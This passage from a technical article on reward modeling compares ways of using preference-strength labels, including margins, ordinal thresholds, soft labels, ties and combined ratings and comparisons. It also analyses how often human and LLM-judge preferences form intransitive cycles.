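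Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses differed clearly. The strength labels were informative, since the finished model agreed with raters on 80.7 per cent of the helpfulness pairs they had called significantly better, but on only 54.7 per cent of those with a negligible difference, where guessing would get 50. Even so, margins did not become standard. Lambert notes that most developers keep only the direction of each preference, and that Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 because the gains shrank with scale. Meta still asked raters for four strengths but, according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), it merged the top two and discarded the other comparisons.

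The main problem with a hand-set margin is that it can determine most of the gap between two scores. If raters choose the livelier poem 80 per cent of the time across a large group of similar pairs, the ordinary loss settles on a gap of 1.39. If all the judgements have the same stated strength and the developer gives that strength a margin of 1, the same judgements produce a gap of 2.15. A margin of 3 raises it to 4.10.

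A margin also does not correspond to any model of how raters choose their answers, because in such a model the probabilities of all the possible answers add up to 100 per cent. If $\sigma(\Delta - m)$ were the probability of an answer with margin $m$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in scores, the probabilities of the eight possible answers (four strengths in each direction) would add up to 187 per cent for two equally good responses and 314 per cent for a gap of 3. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that the expression is the probability that the rater's noisy impression of the gap exceeds $m$. An impression above 3 is also above 2 and above 1, so the loss counts it several times.

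Margins can still be useful even if they don't model how raters judge. Khorasani and colleagues use them in DPO, subtracting the margin from the reward gap and dividing the result by a noise level that a small network estimates for each prompt. They also adjust for response length. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their best version won 68.0 and 65.3 per cent of comparisons against ordinary DPO on two sets of test prompts, as judged by a Skywork reward model. These figures are for the combined method, so they don't show how much the margins contributed.

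A developer can also estimate preference strength instead of asking annotators for it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that margins based on such estimates helped across a whole dataset. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, margins alone brought only minor gains, apparently because the responses already differed so much. They worked better on these pairs when combined with soft labels, which replace a plain win with a target probability such as 0.9.

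### Learning where "slightly better" ends

Statisticians have a standard model for ordered answers, and Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to reward models. As in Thurstone's account, the rater's impression of the difference between two responses equals the score gap, $\Delta$, plus random noise. Cut-off points called thresholds divide the possible impressions into bands, one for each answer, and the rater gives the answer whose band contains the impression. If the noise is logistic, an answer whose band runs from $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ to $\zeta_{\text{high}}$ has the probability

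$$P = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - \Delta)$$

The outermost bands extend to infinity. With a single threshold at zero there are only two possible answers, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. With five answers and thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, it gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Band | Equal scores | A ahead by 1 | A ahead by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
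| A much better | above 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 25.8% | 35.4% | 19.3% |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 24.5% | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| B slightly better | −2 to −0.5 | 25.8% | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| B much better | below −2 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 0.7% |

Training adjusts the thresholds along with the network's weights to raise the probability of the answers that raters gave. The data therefore help determine how wide the band for "slightly better" should be.

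An ordinary win always fits better with a larger score gap, but "slightly better" fits best at a gap of 1.25, the middle of its band, and a tie fits best at zero. If the network scores A above B by 4 and the rater says "slightly better", the loss pulls the scores together with a gradient of 0.85. A margin loss with a margin of 1 would still push them apart, though only weakly. Neither method sets an upper limit on the gap for "much better".

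The scale of the scores still depends partly on the developer's choices. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a network places every training pair in the right band, it can always lower its loss by multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number. They prevent this with a penalty on large thresholds, and the strength of that penalty affects the final scale. They also test a symmetric version, in which the threshold for "A slightly better" mirrors the one for "B slightly better". This halves the number of thresholds to learn and makes sense if raters don't favour whichever response they see first.

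The team trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose labels run from −3 to 3. They compared three ordinal methods against margins, soft labels and a loss that gives strong preferences more weight. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which test whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Each method received twelve average scores, and the symmetric ordinal model came first in seven of them. Its mean across all twelve was 71.1 per cent, against 69.4 for weighting, 69.1 for margins and 66.8 for soft labels.

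The two-point lead is encouraging but not secure, because the team trained each model with only one random seed and several wins were by less than a point. The other two ordinal methods, which did not impose symmetry, averaged 67.6 and 68.0 per cent, below both weighting and margins, so a proper model of the rater evidently does not guarantee a better reward model.

The ordinal model predicted strength of preference better than the other models did. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact label 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one step 72.5 per cent of the time. The other models had thresholds fitted to their finished scores, and the best of them reached 16.1 and 48.7 per cent. This suggests that learning the thresholds together with the scores makes the gaps between scores better reflect strength of preference.

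Afsharrad and colleagues also compared the symmetric model with plain Bradley–Terry on RewardBench. The symmetric model made 282 errors instead of 433, and it scored the wrong response higher by an average of 0.50 points in those cases, compared with 3.83 for Bradley–Terry. They take the second result to mean that the symmetric model's errors are far less severe. But the threshold penalty also keeps all of its scores in a narrow range, so an error of 0.50 may be large relative to its typical score gap. Dividing each error by the typical gap between that model's scores would give a fair comparison.

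### Soft labels and ties

Soft labels offer a simpler way to get a finite gap from one judgement. The developer gives each answer a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "A slightly better", and uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -Z \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-Z)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)$ equals $Z$. The best gap is therefore 0 for a tie, 1.10 for a label of 0.75, and 2.94 for a label of 0.95. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick these numbers by hand, just as they pick margins.

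Liu and colleagues interpret $Z$ as an estimate of the share of people who prefer A, and assume that the estimates are right on average. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer A. If raters can only choose a winner, 80 per cent of the labels should be 1 and the rest 0. If they can also declare a tie, 60 per cent of the labels could be 1 and 40 per cent 0.5. The labels average 0.8 in both cases, but allowing ties reduces their variance from 0.16 to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels lower a measure of how easily a network can fit random noise, so the network should generalise better from the same number of pairs. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of people would prefer the response.

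This argument is weak because strength of preference and agreement among raters are different things. If two responses are identical except that one has a typing error, nearly everyone will call the clean one slightly better. The average label is then about 0.75, although almost 100 per cent of people prefer that response. If the responses differ by a divisive joke, half the raters may call one much better and half may say the same of the other. Liu and colleagues' instruction would bring the labels closer to their assumption, but it asks raters to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

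Their experiments test what happens when the assumption holds. A strong existing reward model supplied the share of people who would prefer each response, and a simulated rater drew labels that matched this share on average. The team trained two small models, with five runs for each type of label, and tested them on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |
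| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels, including ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Win or loss only | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. The type of label hardly mattered on new pairs from the training dataset, where every version scored between 93 and 94 per cent. The labels did not come from people, so the experiments show the value of unbiased fine-grained answers but not whether raters can give them.

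In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Ties did not consistently improve accuracy. The Llama model scored 76.6 per cent on RewardBench without ties, and between 75.5 and 77.5 per cent when they made up a quarter to three quarters of the pairs. But the predicted probabilities improved greatly, with the Gemma model's cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, falling from 6.48 without ties to about 0.6 with them. Ties therefore seem to help mainly by keeping the gaps between responses' scores from growing too large. Training only on ties failed completely, since a network can fit them by giving every response the same score.

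An older method, the Rao–Kupper model, gives ties a probability of their own:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + \lambda e^{s_B}} = \sigma(\Delta - \log \lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. Liu and colleagues argue that this model is unnecessarily complicated, because a reward model need not predict ties, and that extending it to five answers would mean tuning more settings by hand. The second objection has lost much of its force. The Rao–Kupper model is the threshold model with three answers and thresholds at plus and minus $\log \lambda$, and Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds for seven answers automatically. (A developer can also infer ties from disagreement between raters, without offering a tie as an answer.)

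### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

It used to be hard to tell whether comparisons produced better reward models than ratings, because most datasets contained only one or the other. Raters for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset had scored two responses to each of about 10,000 prompts on helpfulness and four other qualities, and had also compared the two responses during the same task. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) filled the gap by releasing these comparisons with the raters' written reasons.

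Raters marked one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or said that neither was valid. They could not declare a tie, because the team wanted them to look harder for small differences. Under the guidelines, "slightly better" was for minor differences or matters of taste between responses that were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. "Much better" covered cases such as a correct answer against a wrong one. If everything else was equal, raters were to prefer the shorter response.

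Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three most similar judgements and rounded their average. They dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even these three differed by more than two points, and the 22 per cent whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Weighted Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements most, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. This rise was inevitable because the team had removed the disagreements. Some of the discarded judgements may have come from careful raters with different tastes.

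The ratings and comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the stated preference. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters showed a consistent preference 45.5 per cent of the time. A five-level scale is too coarse to record many of the differences people notice when they see two responses side by side.

The team then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. The ratings model learned to predict the helpfulness rating by minimising squared error. The comparison models used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, the margin loss, or a new "scaled" loss that multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3). This is equivalent to entering a "much better" comparison three times. The ratings model scored 93.0 per cent on RewardBench, and the comparison models scored as follows:

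| Loss | Trained from the language model | Trained from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, direction only | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| With margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled by strength | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons are about equally good if the training makes proper use of strength of preference. The best recipe used both, training first on ratings and then on comparisons with the scaled loss. The team raised this result to 94.1 by extrapolation, extending the change in the network's weights from the first stage to the second by about half.

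The second stage needed real comparisons. When the team instead used pairs converted from the old ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than the ratings model alone. Reversing the stages gave 92.2, probably because a network that starts from Bradley–Terry scores has very large errors when it begins to predict ratings from 0 to 4. Bradley–Terry scores can fall in any range, and the best model's ran from about −34 to 3 on the benchmark.

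Differences of half a point in these results deserve little weight. For each setting, the team tested several saved versions of the model on RewardBench and reported the best score. When they removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark and trained again, the best recipe's score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The scaled loss's 1.2-point advantage over the other two losses when training from scratch is more convincing, although it also comes from a single comparison.

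The scaled loss did best even though it treats strength more like extra votes than a distance. If 60 per cent of judgements strongly favour the livelier poem and 40 per cent slightly favour the duller one, weighting by strength raises the fitted gap from 0.41 to 1.50. But if raters say "much better" about every pair in a group and choose the livelier poem 80 per cent of the time, the gap stays at 1.39. Wang and colleagues suggest that the loss may also be more robust to mistakes, because raters make more of them on close pairs, which get less weight. If so, stated strength was useful partly as a sign of which judgements to trust.

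The choice of loss made no clear difference to the language models trained with it. Wang and colleagues used the same three losses in DPO and had a judge model compare the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The win rates were 52.8 per cent for direction only, 52.6 with margins and 52.9 with scaling, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points. They describe scaling as the best of the three, but the differences were also small on two other tests. The type of data mattered more. Training on comparisons derived from ratings lowered the win rate to 47.7 per cent on Arena Hard and from 40.4 to 32.6 per cent on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0.

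### When ratings contradict comparisons

Sometimes the lower-rated response wins the comparison. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found such conflicts in 20.15 per cent of the pairs in a training set for models that judge videos of robots. A larger judge model, GPT-5-mini, had produced the labels by rating each item from 1 to 5 and comparing items directly. Training on both the ratings and the comparison for a conflicting pair would push the network in opposite directions.

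Their remedy treats the comparisons as correct and changes the ratings as little as possible until none contradicts a comparison. The method, isotonic regression, works like this for four videos:

1. The judge rates A at 2, B at 1, C at 5 and D at 3. Its comparisons put them in the order B, D, A, C, from worst to best.
2. In that order, the ratings are 1, 3, 2, 5. They should never fall, but they drop from 3 to 2 between D and A.
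3. The method replaces D's and A's ratings with their average, giving 1, 2.5, 2.5, 5. If this average had been lower than B's rating, it would have averaged all three, and so on.
4. Rounding halves upwards gives 1, 3, 3, 5, so the only lasting change is that A moves from 2 to 3.

Before rounding, pooling makes the smallest possible correction, measured by the sum of squared changes. Moving D and A by half a point each gives a sum of 0.5, while moving one of them by a whole point gives 1. A drawback is that A and D now have the same rating, although the judge said that A was better. The team report that conflicts fell from 20.15 per cent to zero, but they count only reversals, so they leave out pairs like this.

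The team prove that the correction, before rounding, never increases the total squared error between the ratings and the true ones. The proof assumes that the comparisons match the true order. If D really deserves 3 and A deserves 2, the original ratings were correct and the mistaken comparison made both wrong. The comparisons must also contain no cycles, because a cycle gives no consistent order to follow. Fewer than 1 per cent of these groups, which had at most three items each, contained cycles, and experts relabelled those.

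The comparisons may be more trustworthy than the ratings. In a sample of 1,000 test items, the finished model's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human judgements, and its ratings only 0.42. It is less clear whether correcting the ratings improved the model. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the raw labels scored 77.09 on the team's overall measure, which averages accuracy on ratings and comparisons. Keeping only the ratings that had needed no correction lowered the score to 76.59. Adding the corrected ratings in a further stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 77.96, but the model trained on raw labels had no such stage, so the extra training might explain the improvement.

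Consistency improved more. The model's own ratings and comparisons agreed on 71.90 per cent of test pairs, up from 64.81 per cent, although much of this rise also came with the reinforcement learning stage.

### Using ratings to set the scale

A developer can use comparisons and individual ratings for different purposes, rather than letting the comparisons overrule the ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* for Chinese paintings, where taste unavoidably affects judgements. They recruited fifteen experts, five for each of three categories such as landscapes, and gave each group 50 paintings. Each expert rated every painting in their group's set from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. Each also compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs on each quality, with ties allowed, for a total of 45,900 comparisons across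 all the experts.

The experts agreed with each other more when making comparisons than when giving ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement among several rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Each expert's ranking was based on 612 comparisons or 50 ratings, so mistakes should average out more in the comparisons. But Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced more agreement when they equalised the number of judgements.

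Comparisons still left the scale open, and nobody had compared a landscape with a portrait. To fix the scale, the team picked out "anchor" paintings, whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. They fitted scores to the comparisons with Elo updates, and after each pass through the data they moved the anchors part of the way towards the values that their ratings implied. They then converted each fitted score $q$ to the 1–5 scale:

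$$\hat{s} = 1 + 4\,\sigma(aq + b)$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ to the anchors from all categories at once. The comparisons mostly determine the order of the paintings, and the anchors determine where the scores fall between 1 and 5.

As a check, the team repeated the procedure with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that includes ties. The two sets of scores implied the same decision for 98.5 per cent of pairs and differed by 0.157 points on average. Without anchors, the average difference rose to 0.282. The choice of fitting method therefore matters little when anchors are used, but the scores could still be wrong, since both methods used the same anchors and would share any error in them.

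Ratings could also help with reward models, which have no comparisons between prompts, by showing that both answers to one prompt are excellent and both answers to another are poor. But this only works if a rating of 4 means the same thing for every prompt. In the painting study, different experts judged each category, so a strict group of landscape experts would have lowered the scores of all the landscapes, and no comparison could have revealed it.

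### Whether raters mean the same thing by "slightly"

All of these methods are simplest if raters use the words and numbers in the same way as each other, but there is good reason to doubt that they do. *PEBS* (2026), which deals with ratings from 0 to 100, notes that some raters bunch their scores together, some spread them out, and some are consistently generous or harsh. A single scale fitted to all raters describes an average rater who may not resemble any real one.

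The threshold model shows how the same problem affects comparisons. Suppose A is ahead of B by 2 points. A cautious rater who says "much better" only when the perceived gap is above 3 will say it 27 per cent of the time. A more emphatic rater with a threshold of 1 will say it 73 per cent of the time. Both perceive the responses in the same way, with the same amount of noise, but a model that uses one threshold for all raters will tend to infer a larger gap from the emphatic rater's answers.

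The effect of differences in raters' language depends on how developers assign prompts. If they assign them at random, a large reward model will mostly average out the differences. If cautious raters judge code and emphatic raters judge poems, the model will learn smaller score gaps between code samples than between poems that differ as much in quality. It may still rank the responses to each prompt well, but in reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the policy will have less incentive to improve its code.

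In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad and colleagues moved every strength label one step up or down, and accuracy on RewardBench barely changed (84.6 per cent, against 84.3 with the original labels). They present this as a test of raters who consistently use the wrong thresholds, but they chose the direction of each shift at random, so the errors largely cancelled out. A single step can also never turn a preference for A into a preference for B. A rater who always exaggerates would create a different problem, especially if that person judged only certain kinds of prompt, and the paper's robustness tests don't settle how serious it would be.

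Clearer instructions, like Nvidia's, should help. Individual raters are also less consistent when their preference is slight. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who judged the same pair again chose the same side in 17 of 29 cases (59 per cent) when they had first answered "slightly better", and in 74 per cent of cases when they had first answered "much better". This supports giving slight preferences less weight, but it doesn't show how far apart the scores should be.

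Developers can also model the differences between raters. Estimating a separate set of thresholds for each rater would be most direct, but someone who has judged only twenty pairs provides too little data for this. *PEBS* handles a similar problem with ratings by estimating a stretch and a shift for each rater and pulling uncertain estimates towards values typical of the group. Kaufmann and colleagues make the weaker assumption that a rater's "clear" preferences are stronger than the same rater's "slight" ones, and never compare strength labels between raters. This works however emphatic each rater is, provided that each uses the labels consistently, but it discards any information about whether one rater's strong preference is larger than another's.

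## How often preferences form cycles

Scores always put responses in a consistent order, but pairwise preferences can form cycles. If raters prefer poem A to poem B, B to C, and C to A, any reward model that scores the poems will get at least one of those preferences wrong. Some cycles come from mistakes and others reflect preferences that people really hold, so a developer who finds cycles needs to know which kind they are.

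### Where cycles come from

The simplest cause is chance error, such as a wrong click that puts the worst of three responses above the best.

A rater can also apply different criteria to different pairs. Suppose answers A, B and C to a tax question deserve 9, 8 and 7 out of ten for accuracy, but 1, 2 and 3 for clarity. The rater picks the more accurate answer if the accuracy gap is at least 2 points, and the clearer answer otherwise. The rater therefore prefers B to A and C to B for clarity, but A to C for accuracy. This cycle results from the rater's rule rather than a mistake, so it would recur if the rater judged the same pairs again.

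Some judge models do something similar. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) told judge models to compare responses only on how well they followed three formatting instructions. They then rewrote the worse response in a more assertive tone. This reduced the judges' accuracy more when that response had broken one or two of the instructions than when it had broken all three. Tone therefore influenced close pairs more than lopsided ones, much as clarity did for the tax answers. The experiment didn't test for cycles, but it shows that judge models can behave in the way needed for cycles to form.

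Finally, a group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is careful and consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the poems A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

How often this group produces cycles depends on who judges which pair. If one rater judges all three pairs, a cycle never appears. If a different, randomly chosen rater judges each pair, a cycle appears a third of the time. If a very large sample of the group votes on each pair, a cycle appears almost every time.

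### Counting them

Researchers usually count cycles among three responses, or triads, because every longer cycle contains one. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle when C beats A, and A, C and D form one when A beats C.

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count these cycles from the number of wins alone. It requires one judgement of every pair, with no ties. If there are $n$ responses and response $i$ has $a_i$ wins, the number of cycles is

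$$c = \frac{n(n-1)(2n-1)}{12} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2$$

Suppose five responses have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. The first term is 5 × 4 × 9 / 12, or 15. The squares of the wins add up to 26, and half of that is 13, so there are 15 − 13 = 2 cycles.

The formula works because a triad without a cycle has exactly one response that beats the other two. The response with 4 wins beats both others in 6 triads, the number of ways to choose two of the four responses it beat. Each response with 2 wins does so in one triad, and those with 1 win never do. That makes 8 of the 10 triads, so the other 2 must be cycles.

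The number of cycles is a poor measure of the number of mistakes. In this example, the results might be that A beats everything, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. This gives two cycles, B-C-E and B-D-E. Both depend on E's win over B, and reversing that one result puts all five responses in order. In an otherwise perfect ranking, one mistake between responses $k$ places apart creates $k-1$ cycles. A mistake between neighbours creates none, although raters are most likely to misjudge neighbours.

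Kendall and Babington Smith also proposed a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the largest possible number. Five responses can have at most 5 cycles, so the 2 cycles here give a coefficient of 0.6. This is weak evidence of consistency, because someone who flipped a coin for each pair would average 2.5 cycles and would get 2 or fewer 47 per cent of the time. The coefficient is more informative for larger sets. With 30 responses there are 4,060 triads, of which at most 1,120 can be cycles. Coin flipping produces 1,015 cycles on average, which gives a coefficient of 0.09.

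### The rate that chance produces

The three pairwise comparisons among three items have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, one in each direction. A rater who chooses at random will therefore produce cycles in 25 per cent of triads on average. A rate of 10 or 15 per cent is better than chance, but errors in judgement can produce it even when the true preferences are perfectly ordered.

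Suppose A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 73.1 per cent of the time, B to C equally often, and A to C 88.1 per cent of the time. With one judgement per pair, the chance of A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119, or 6.4 per cent. The chance of the reverse cycle is 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881, which is also 6.4 per cent. Together they make 12.7 per cent. The rate depends heavily on how far apart the responses are:

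| Gap between neighbouring scores | Better neighbour wins | Triads that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 73% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.4% |

A low rate of cycles does not guarantee that raters judge close pairs accurately. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, simulated 30 items whose neighbouring scores were 0.3 apart. At that distance a rater gets 43 per cent of neighbouring pairs wrong. The average coefficient of consistency was still about 0.86, meaning that only about 4 per cent of triads formed cycles. Most triads contained items that were far apart and easy to order.

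Repeated judgements help to separate chance errors from a divided group. If the majority of nine raters decides each pair, the cycle rate for scores one unit apart falls from 12.7 to 0.6 per cent. In the group divided between three rankings, using nine fresh raters per pair raises the rate from 33 to 63 per cent. The direction of the cycles also helps, because under Bradley–Terry both directions are equally likely whatever the scores. In the divided group, with one random rater per pair, A over B over C over A occurs eight times as often as the reverse.

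### Rates for judge models

Several recent studies have measured how often judge models produce cycles, but their designs differ so much that the rates need careful comparison.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) chose four sets of three language models, some similar in quality and some far apart, and had a judge compare the three models' answers to each instruction they used from AlpacaEval. The judge saw each pair of answers twice in each order, and the team averaged its preferences. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions, asking about each pair three times and keeping the majority verdict.

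Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used MT-Bench, which has six responses to each of 160 prompts. They showed an LLM judge each pair of responses in both orders and compared two ways of reading its output. The first takes the most likely answer in each order and calls the pair a tie if the two answers disagree. The second averages the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner. Tripathi and colleagues measured cycles on UltraFeedback, a public dataset, varying the order of the responses.

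| Study | Judge model | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, most likely answer | 2.2–2.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, averaged probabilities | 0.3–0.7% |
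| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, most likely answer | 21.8–23.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, averaged probabilities | 2.3–4.0% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 10.8% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% |

Stronger judges generally produced fewer cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to the coin-flipping rate, probably because its preferences were sensitive to the order of the responses. Xu and colleagues found that on more than 96 per cent of instructions, swapping the responses changed at least one of its three preferences. When a judge reacts mainly to position, averaging the two orders leaves only tiny differences to decide the result.

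GPT-4-Turbo behaved more as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Its cycle rate was 4.0 per cent when all three models were far apart in quality and 8.5 per cent when all three were similar. Some cycles remained even on instructions where the order of the responses didn't change its preferences. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's criteria may vary from pair to pair when quality is similar. That is plausible, but the Bradley–Terry model also predicts more cycles among similar responses, so the pattern isn't enough to identify the cause.

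Much of the variation in the table comes from differences in method. GPT-4o's rate is 4.7 per cent in one study and 0.3 per cent under one setting in another. Wang and colleagues count a violation whenever A beats B, B beats or ties with C, and A fails to beat C, so a triple with two ties can count without forming a full cycle. Using only a judge's most likely answer creates many ties when the judge has a strong position bias, which probably explains much of Llama-3.1-8B's high rate. Tripathi and colleagues also record a violation whenever A fails to beat C, and their judges could declare ties.

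Jahan and colleagues class a triad as untestable if the response shared by the first two comparisons wins both, because the third comparison then can't complete a cycle. If every judgement were a coin flip, 25 per cent of all triads would form cycles, or 33 per cent if untestable triads were left out of the total. Their cycle rate of 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5 may therefore be less alarming than the same rate calculated over all triads.

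These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well produce fewer cycles. In the robot-video study, for example, GPT-5-mini's comparisons formed cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of small groups.

### Consistency and accuracy

The cycle rate measures a judge's consistency, which the evidence suggests is only loosely related to its accuracy. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response will never produce a cycle, however bad its choices are. Jahan and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 matched human preferences 69.4, 68.4 and 68.3 per cent of the time, although Gemini's cycle rate was more than three times GPT-4o's.

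On MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation first made pairwise choices more accurate but slightly less consistent. For Llama-3.1-8B with averaged probabilities, accuracy rose from 76.5 to 80.0 per cent and the violation rate from 2.3 to 4.0 per cent. Xu and colleagues also found more cycles when the judge reasoned first, even though its position bias fell.

Consistency within a set of comparisons also differs from stability between runs. Pokharel and colleagues had three small judge models rank homeless households by their need for housing and emergency patients by urgency. Llama produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen gave the most stable rankings on all four, despite producing the most cycles on three. A judge can repeat the same cycle on every run, and a judge with no cycles is still useless if it produces a new ranking each time.

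Pokharel and colleagues also found that the cycle rate stayed about the same as they increased the number of households or patients. In their simulation with equally spaced scores, the rate fell roughly with the square of the number of items. They conclude that the judges' errors do not depend on the distance between items in the way that Bradley–Terry assumes. The experiment does not support this conclusion, because they drew the smaller sets at random from the full set, and a random subset has the same cycle rate on average whatever the judge does. The rate fell in the simulation because each new item extended the range of scores, which made a typical triad easier to judge.

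The result is still useful because it lets a developer estimate the rate for a much larger set from a small random sample. Judging every pair among 30 items takes 435 comparisons. Judging a random 40 per cent of pairs takes less work, but only 6.4 per cent of triads will then have all three comparisons.

Averaging over prompts hides most cycles. Xu and colleagues compared 20 language models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and found no cycles among their overall win rates, despite the cycles on individual instructions. The win rates still didn't fit a single scale exactly. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, so both should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72 per cent of the time and GPT-4o won 68 per cent. Such small discrepancies affected leaderboards that compare every model with one reference model. Only 20 per cent of the models kept the same rank whichever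 of the 20 was the reference.

### Rates for people

None of the rates in the table describes human raters. Jahan and colleagues built a dataset containing 1.3 million human preferences, but they measured cycles only in the judge models' choices. Wang and colleagues note that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Such a dataset would help to show when a judge model's cycles match people's.

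The usual ways of collecting human preferences make cycles hard to observe. A cycle needs at least three responses, so a prompt with only one pair can't produce one. InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses in a list, which also rules cycles out. Almost all of the preferences in the dataset from Jahan and colleagues come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a later comment with a higher vote score counts as preferred to an earlier one. These preferences can't form a cycle either, because they follow the numerical order of the vote scores.

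Measuring how often one person's preferences form cycles requires that person to compare at least three responses to the same prompt in every possible pair. The experts in the study of Chinese paintings came close to this, each comparing about half of the possible pairs of 50 paintings. If those pairs were a random half, each expert would have compared all three pairs in about 2,400 triads for each quality, enough for a fairly precise estimate.

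Any cycle rate measured in human raters would also need to be compared with the rate expected from error alone. If a rater is wrong with the same probability $e$ on every pair, the expected cycle rate is $e(1-e)$. The earlier estimate for InstructGPT's raters was one error in six, assuming all their disagreement is error. At that error rate, 14 per cent of triads would form cycles by chance, so a measured rate near 14 per cent would be no evidence that the raters' preferences were really circular.

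### When no reward model can fit

The consequences are clearer when majority preferences form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward model can score the majority's preferred response higher in every pair exactly when there is no such cycle.

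No set of scores can match preferences that form a cycle. If A must score above B, B above C and C above A, then A must score above itself. If there are no cycles, one response beats all the others, so we can give it the highest score, remove it and repeat with the rest.

This definition is weak because it requires only the right order. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, 80 per cent prefer B to C, and 55 per cent prefer A to C. There is no cycle, so a reward model can rank the three correctly. But under Bradley–Terry, the first two percentages imply that 94 per cent prefer A to C, so no choice of scores can match all three. The absence of cycles is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a Bradley–Terry model to fit.

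A cycle doesn't always prevent a reward model from ranking the best response first. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle, with majorities of 51, 51 and 54 per cent, but a fourth beats each of them. No reward model can reproduce all the majorities, but one can still give the fourth response the highest score. Best-of-N sampling with that model would then select the fourth response whenever it is among the candidates.

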